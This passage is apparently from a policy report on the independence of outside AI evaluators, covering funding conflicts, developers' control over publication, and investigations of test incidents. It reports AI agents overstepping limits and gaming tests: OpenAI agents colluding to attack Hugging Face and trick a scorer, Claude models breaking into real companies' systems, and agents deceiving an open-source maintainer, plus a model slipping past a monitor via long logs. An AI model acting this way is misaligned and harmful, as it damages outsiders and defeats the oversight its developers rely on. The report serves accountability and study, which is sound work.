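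Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. Still, its owners might sell one day, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer.

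### For-profit evaluators

Investors see a business in evaluation. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Its investors will want a return, so it needs paying customers.

Whether that makes an evaluator less reliable depends on who its customers are. A bank that pays to find out which model reads contracts best wants an accurate answer and will go elsewhere if the ranking proves wrong, whereas a developer that pays to be ranked wants a high rank. A for-profit evaluator with many customers outside the AI industry could therefore be more independent than a nonprofit that relies on one developer for access.

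Large clients are harder to avoid in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client usually counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Under a 10% limit, an auditor could get at most half of its income from five frontier developers. An auditor that works only on frontier AI would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

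### The standards evaluators have proposed

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, as quoted by AFP, were that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted the letter with the business Accenture already had with Anthropic.

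| Evaluator and developer | Does the developer own or govern it? | Other significant business together? | Could payment depend on findings? | Pressure the letter's conditions miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | None known | No; METR takes no payment | Free access, personal ties, donors |
| Accenture at Anthropic | No | Yes, a joint business group | No sign of it | Hope of a renewed contract |
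| Transluce at OpenAI | No | None known | No; Transluce takes no payment | Need for access in 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Unclear | Possible sale to OpenAI |

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. METR and Transluce appear to meet all the conditions, but both still need the developer's goodwill, so the letter rightly calls its conditions a minimum.

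The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025, goes into more detail in its AEF-1 standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, payment should also not depend on results, and evaluators should choose their own methods.

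SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra shows how the standard works in practice. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, and it then received four, NPR reports. The disclosure showed readers that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time, which a test score alone would not have shown, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time.

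Brundage and colleagues ask for more than disclosure. They say the lead auditor should hold no shares in the company under audit, and the rest of the team should disclose any they hold. They also say audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period before working on an audit of that developer. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a founding member of the forum.

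OpenAI took a milder position in September, saying that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but when most readers can't judge how much a conflict matters, a cooling-off period protects them better because it keeps the conflicted person off the job.

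But strict rules would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Many also hold shares in private AI companies and can't sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor without such ties. They acknowledge that the lead could end up in charge in name only, while the expert does the real work. But the lead would still have to sign the conclusion, and research on financial auditing suggests that requiring a signature improves the work.

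### Governments are interested parties too

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so neither has to win contracts from developers, but their political superiors have their own interests. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, ran CAISI for four days before the administration pushed him out. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware, but The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company.

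Officials seem to have worried about Burns's sympathies at least as much as about an ordinary conflict of interest. The reported concern was about Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, and Burns had already given up his financial stake. There is still a reasonable argument against letting someone run a testing centre so soon after working for a company whose models it tests. But future directors may conclude that they must also avoid seeming friendly to a company the White House dislikes.

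The dispute also created a conflict within the government. While CAISI tested Anthropic's models, the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply chain risk, a designation that a federal judge called "Orwellian". President Trump and his defence secretary had also outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government. A CAISI report on Claude would have helped the Pentagon's case if it was damaging and embarrassed the Pentagon if it was glowing. There is no sign that CAISI changed a result for either reason, but this would be easier to rule out if the centre published the same tests for every American developer.

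### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative over two years and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

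- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the independent measurements put the true share at about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

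Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some firms audited factories under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement. Factories responded to the new system by cutting their pollution about 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely pollution levels varied between factories.

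The experiment combined random assignment, central payment and rechecks, so its main result can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment could not expect the whole improvement.

The Gujarat auditors also reported false numbers in many cases, and nobody has found anything like that among AI evaluators. The same remedy might work less well on the subtler bias in the Heron example. But subtle bias is harder to detect, which is a reason to design the system to prevent it.

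### Which remedies would work for AI?

A central pool of money is the easiest feature to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, insurers, or large business customers. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would raise $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget. Insurers are attractive funders because they lose money if an evaluator understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

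Developers' contributions to the pool have to be compulsory, or at least committed for several years. If developers could withdraw their money after a critical report, all the evaluators would still depend on them for funding. Even a well-protected pool would only address fees, and evaluators would still need developers to grant them access. Transluce, for example, currently takes no fee from OpenAI but needs its permission to see anything.

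Assigning evaluators at random is harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure the same pollutants, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, says there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide. They specialise, so a lottery might send SecureBio's biologists to look for deception and Apollo Research to examine a model's knowledge of viruses. Some subjects may have only two or three qualified teams, so a developer could guess which one it would get.

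A third party could still choose the evaluator, even without much randomness. The developer would describe the work, and an independent body would pick from the qualified teams. The developer could object to a team only for a stated reason, such as a security risk, and could not choose the replacement. This would stop developers from picking the evaluator who reports 2%, and it needs no more evaluators than exist today. The AI Evaluator Forum could not easily choose because its members want the work, so a government institute or a new body would be better.

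Rechecks would probably transfer to AI better than random assignment would. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with another instrument. For AI, a second team could mark the same transcripts again, as long as the developer and the first evaluator had kept them, and could rerun some tests on the same checkpoint. If a reviewer rechecked one evaluation in five without warning, there would be about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of an evaluator's next ten. The reviewer may honestly disagree with her about a case, since AI has no equivalent of a legal limit for particles, but if she always excused arguable cases like Heron's 16, the pattern would become visible.

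Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could recheck a sample of audits with only a small staff, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. However, it couldn't easily recheck what an embedded evaluator learns from an interview or from watching a training run.

Rotation suits the field least at present. Replacing an evaluator after a few years would limit friendships and the desire to keep a familiar client, but a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems. Rotating only the lead evaluator would be a sensible compromise. Reuters reported in October that developers and evaluators were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, five developers would need five of the few qualified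 evaluators, and each evaluator would depend on a single developer for its embedded work. If it covered only individuals, METR could keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Published standards such as AEF-1 cost the least, and evaluators should use them now, but relying on them alone is risky. In Gujarat, the rules set a pollution limit, and auditors who depended on the factories for work falsely reported readings that met it.

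Someone also has to make developers accept the remedies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation will change this. Freedman also wants government oversight, fearing that evaluators who need the labs' revenue will begin "rubber-stamping". Until such a law exists, evaluators could get better terms by acting together. If every member of the AI Evaluator Forum refused to sign off on a four-day biology test, a developer would have few credible alternatives, though it could still hire a consultancy or release the model without an outside test.

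## Who decides what the public learns from an evaluation?

Evaluators usually write their own conclusions, but the developer controls much of the evidence readers would need to check those conclusions. The contract between them determines the extent of that control. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a strong say over what embedded evaluators publish. The terms both companies later announced give evaluators more freedom, but a developer can still remove confidential evidence, and evaluators new to Anthropic need its approval to publish anything.

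### From the evaluator's notes to the reader

Suppose an evaluator works inside the company that makes Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections. She tests the monitor that should catch Heron misbehaving, and her notes contain four things:

- Heron got 30 of 200 harmless acts of sabotage past the monitor.
- The monitor fails because it stops reading long logs partway through.
- An engineer told her that his team knew about the problem before the launch.
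- An unreleased successor to Heron got 58 of 200 acts past the same monitor.

An evaluator may soften her report before anyone asks her to, and no contract can prevent that. METR and Redwood Research softened their report on the Hugging Face attack somewhat in this way, Reuters found. They said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which redacted non-public information as well. The two groups said nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and they stood by their findings.

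Reuters saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A contract like this gives the developer a veto over publishing test results if it counts every unpublished result as confidential, but it does little harm if it covers only a short list of secrets.

The developer then reads her draft. This is useful because she may have misunderstood how the monitor works, but it also lets the company argue about tone and ask for redactions.

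Publication may also have to wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's protocols of November 2026 include "responsible disclosure periods".

Delaying publication can be reasonable, but Heron's customers keep relying on a faulty monitor during the delay. METR and Redwood ended their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August and published their summary ten weeks later, on 22 October.

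Many readers will see only the developer's summary in the system card. For Heron, the developer might write, "External testers suggested improvements to our monitoring, which we have since made." Even if that were true, a reader would learn almost nothing from it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra was much more informative, but its summary of UK AISI's test still left out the comparison with an older model.

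### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that the companies were worried about trade secrets and that both wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October.

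By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have become more open in its negotiations with some evaluators, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in a later Reuters story carried by NDTV. Reuters reported no similar change at OpenAI in those three days.

Neither company flatly denied the report. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, so it may have described some accurately. Anthropic also said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A company could follow all of these policies and still remove the most important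 paragraph of a report.

The account of what the companies wanted on 5 October depends on anonymous sources, and anyone close to the talks had an interest in their outcome. The contract Reuters saw is stronger evidence, but it shows only what some existing agreements allow.

METR (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and the two other companies in its Frontier Risk Report could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. OpenAI's terms were tighter for the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood saw the company's internal code. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

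OpenAI may understandably have wanted more control because the evaluators saw more. But if deeper access always came with tighter limits on publication, embedded evaluators could end up telling the public less than other testers do, despite knowing more. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

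### OpenAI's November terms

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the rest of its work. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

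The protection for unfavourable findings is worth having, but it would be hard to enforce. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding can usually find a respectable reason to withhold the evidence for it. The evaluator then publishes the conclusion without that evidence, and the company's defenders can call it unproven.

Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, called attestation, of facts it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff, unless it can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember or not know the whole story. But it relies on OpenAI to confirm facts that could embarrass it, and readers who learn that OpenAI declined can't tell whether the fact was false, secret or awkward. OpenAI could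 solve much of this problem by giving its reason each time it declines.

Asking for attestation may also expose the source. If Apollo can speak to eight people and only two of them work on the monitor, OpenAI can infer from a request to confirm a fact about the monitor that the source is probably one of those two. To protect the source, an evaluator would look for a document that proves the same fact, but she can find one only if she has access to the right records.

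Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee.

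Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before its release. The committee will get the unredacted findings, so somebody with authority over OpenAI will know about such a problem, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

### Anthropic's terms for old and new evaluators

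An evaluator's right to publish depends on which of Anthropic's three tiers it is in. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR, in the highest tier, has similar rights.

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined" categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company in Spanish. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Fixing the categories in advance makes it harder for the company to read a damaging draft and then claim that the damaging part is a trade secret.

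The approval rule for new evaluators is harder to defend. Anthropic could reasonably want to read a new firm's first few reports before publication, since the firm may not know which details are sensitive, but it doesn't need the power to block a report to do that. Infobae also reports that Anthropic lists freedom to publish without prior restrictions among the four things evaluators of frontier models need, yet evaluators in its lowest tier lack that freedom. Because Anthropic decides who moves up, they have reason to soften criticism in their early reports. It is possible to get approval, as SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

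### What a reader would learn about Heron

The table shows how the published terms apply to the four things in the evaluator's notes. "Unclear" means the terms described above do not settle the point.

| What the evaluator found | Apollo's terms at OpenAI | Transluce's terms at OpenAI | METR's terms at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron got 30 of 200 acts past the monitor | The conclusion stays. OpenAI may ask to redact the figure as confidential | The same | Both stay, unless the figure falls into a predefined category |
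| The monitor stops reading long logs | Probably redacted | Probably redacted | Probably redacted, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| Staff knew before the launch | Only with attestation or independent proof | Unclear | Unclear |
| The successor got 58 of 200 acts past | Unclear | Kept from the public, but the board committee sees it | Unclear |

If the developer used every power it has under Apollo's terms, the published passage might read: "The monitor misses some acts of sabotage. The developer has withheld our measurements and the cause, so readers cannot judge how often this happens. The developer declined to confirm information from staff about when it learned of the problem, and we could not establish the date ourselves."

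A reader of this passage couldn't tell whether the monitor missed one act in 200 or one in 100, which is a big difference to a customer. But she would know that a problem exists and that the developer would not confirm when it learned of the problem. A journalist or a member of Congress would know what to ask. Under the summer pilot, the evaluator could have published only a broad summary and could not have mentioned the redactions. In Anthropic's lowest tier, the passage would need the company's approval before anyone outside saw it.

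### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what staff feel free to tell them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI and the former employees disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

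Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

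OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. It also said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

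The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If so, OpenAI and the researchers agree that contact with evaluators was involved, but disagree about whether anyone shared something improper. OpenAI also told reporters that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm. It has not publicly identified the information or explained how the three mishandled it. Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

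The dismissals can discourage staff from talking, whichever account is right. CNBC reported that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them. It signed those contracts in November, which counts against the fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR.

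But staff also need a clear written rule on what they may say to METR, which a contract with METR doesn't give them. Few people would risk their job to find out whether whistleblower law protects an informal remark. Anthropic's rule is fairly easy to follow. Employees can talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about three subjects. OpenAI's list of approved contacts also gives the people on it some protection, but other employees have good reason to keep quiet.

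### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but they justify different kinds of secrecy.

The case for withholding attack details is strong but usually temporary. If the evaluator published how Heron's monitor fails, anyone trying to misuse Heron could hide the important step at the end of a long log. Once the developer has fixed the monitor and someone has checked the fix, most of the danger is gone, and the evaluator should be able to publish the cause.

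Personal data rarely justifies withholding a finding. An evaluator who reads customers' conversations shouldn't publish them, but she can, without identifying anyone, report how often Heron lied in them.

Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the secret may be the reason for concern. Suppose a new training method makes Heron cheaper to run but also causes it to hide its reasoning. A rival would want to know the method, and the public can't understand the risk without knowing something about it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and safety information leads to arguments and redactions. The evaluator could say that "a recent change to training made Heron's reasoning less reliable as evidence" and leave out how the change works. This would give competitors a hint, but the developer should accept that if it wants people to believe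 its safety claims.

When a developer keeps evidence secret, readers have to trust people they can't check. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR reviewed that section, but not whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Readers therefore had to trust Anthropic's summary of the evidence, METR's judgement of the argument, and Anthropic's decision about what to publish.

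METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but they no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word that the redactions were justified.

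A statement like this also makes other reports more trustworthy. Suppose ten evaluators each report that they found no serious problem, but developers have removed important evidence from two reports. If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers have to be equally suspicious of all ten. If evaluators must mention every redaction that affects a conclusion, readers can discount those two and rely more on the other eight. A developer that redacts little should want this rule, because without it readers can't tell its reports from those of a developer that redacts a lot.

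How much the public learns depends on what the evaluator is allowed to say. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made "major" redactions, though what counts as major is open to dispute. Apollo Research can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. These terms are public, unlike the federal framework for testing covered models, so readers can check whether evaluators use them in the coming reports.

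Evaluators still have to be willing to use these rights against companies whose cooperation they need. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A standard form would make it easier for them to be frank. Every report would have to state what kind of evidence the developer withheld, why, whether this changed the conclusion and when the evidence could be released. Evaluators who answered would only be following the rules, so the developer would find it harder to treat their answers as an attack.

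## Who investigates when a model under test harms outsiders?

Between January and July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI acted against real companies and people who had no part in the tests. The organisation that ran each test investigated itself first, then invited METR to examine some or all of what had happened. Every outside technical investigation began with such an invitation, though courts and regulators may still act.

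### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it, stopped the agents, and disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to link the agents to the attack, and it announced its role on 21 July.

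In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is a generous description of an alert that came three days after the victim had gone public. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is franker about what the company missed:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet.
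- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test later involved in the attack. The on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

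On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI for an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried it out and described it in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in their analysis.

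The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and they spoke to nine researchers. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied a larger set, based on a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators would have had to trust OpenAI's selection if they had not tested how complete their collection was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

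They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and agents did so even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. A company acting on the first explanation might have secured the solutions without removing the incentive to cheat.

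OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the agreement limited the team to seven questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. At OpenAI's request, one question was whether the test itself had contributed. It had, because perhaps 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair, but its answer shifts some of the blame from the model to the test.

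The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests, but the exclusions prevented the investigators from pursuing this.

They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside from rerunning the model with different instructions to see what made it misbehave.

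The investigators had too much text to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for the other 5% or so of the activity. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out.

### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The METR and Redwood report is about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's covers the damage at Hugging Face, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July, and the warning signs. The company missed those warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

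METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore has an outside check on the agents' behavior but has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff did. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate findings, but as part of assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face published its own technical account, which Fortune (2026) described as providing "receipts". That account is valuable because Hugging Face, as the victim, kept its own records, although OpenAI contributed to the account.

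On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the small team, the narrow scope and OpenAI's right to redact. One argued that nobody could call the result independent "in any sense", which goes too far, since the investigators contradicted OpenAI on the agents' motive and got it to supply much better data. But the commenters are right that OpenAI chose the investigation's subject.

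### The tests built by Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three to test environments run by Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did.

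Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm when it accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party's machine in January, and the company missed it in its July review because it had left out a set of test sessions. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Irregular had built the evaluations in all four cases, as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*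 reports.

Other developers were affected too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one scenario, engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Several customers' models then attacked the real site. Irregular says the disclosures that followed Anthropic's all concern this problem. It doesn't name the customers, so its account doesn't show whether Meta or Google was among them.

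The shared scenario matches Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic says the other two incidents from July came from different scenarios. Counting each developer's disclosure separately would exaggerate the number of faulty tests, but several developers' models still attacked the website owner's systems.

### Dividing the responsibility

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said both companies could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular admitted that its staff had overlooked the real website, and said it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete such tests.

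Neither company's account identifies who should have confirmed that the connection was closed. The contract or the set-up instructions would probably settle this. Until an outsider reads them, "shared responsibility" leaves unclear who failed to do what. Anthropic is right to accept the larger share, because it hired the contractor, supplied models without their usual safeguards, and gave those models a prompt with a false statement about the internet.

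Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had found two recurring faults in the models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. The models discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and they would take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the second diagnosis, which reflects worse on its product than the first.

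Anthropic acted quickly once it looked. It notified Irregular on 27 July, contacted the affected organisations it could reach, and published its findings on 30 July. But the earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been unlikely to reveal the three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

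Irregular waited to publish until its customers had commented. A contractor has good reason to do this, but Irregular was also the company best placed to warn that several developers had the same problem.

### UK AISI's own incident

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

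That means Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

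The institute disclosed that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, which it called common practice. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this risk as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring designed for the test. It also reported that in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat going outside the task as the only way to succeed, and that nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or trick people.

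General security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The report was public by 5 August, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*).

Judging by the dates, a warning from Anthropic might have helped UK AISI. Anthropic halted its own hacking tests on 23 July and identified the Mythos 5 incident on 24 July. UK AISI's agents began misbehaving the next day, and most of the misbehaviour came from Mythos 5. Neither organisation's account mentions a private warning. Anthropic was still working out what had happened, but it could already have told other testers that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Irregular has since called for clearer ways to share such information between organisations.

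### Who checks the evaluator?

UK AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit, review the incident independently and was still working out the scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have also turned to METR, with Redwood joining it at OpenAI. METR is a reasonable choice because few groups can competently read thousands of agent transcripts. But it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access, and it now has staff embedded at Anthropic.

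METR is also an evaluator, and evaluators may share bad habits. If most of them consider open internet access normal, a reviewer from the same field may not question it. An investigation of a failed test should therefore include someone from outside the field, such as a specialist in industrial accidents or network security.

Irregular is the hardest of them to check. It is investigating itself and mentions no outside reviewer in its account. METR's agreement is with Anthropic, so METR may learn how Claude behaved in Irregular's tests without seeing what went wrong for Irregular's other customers.

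### What evaluators owe to outsiders

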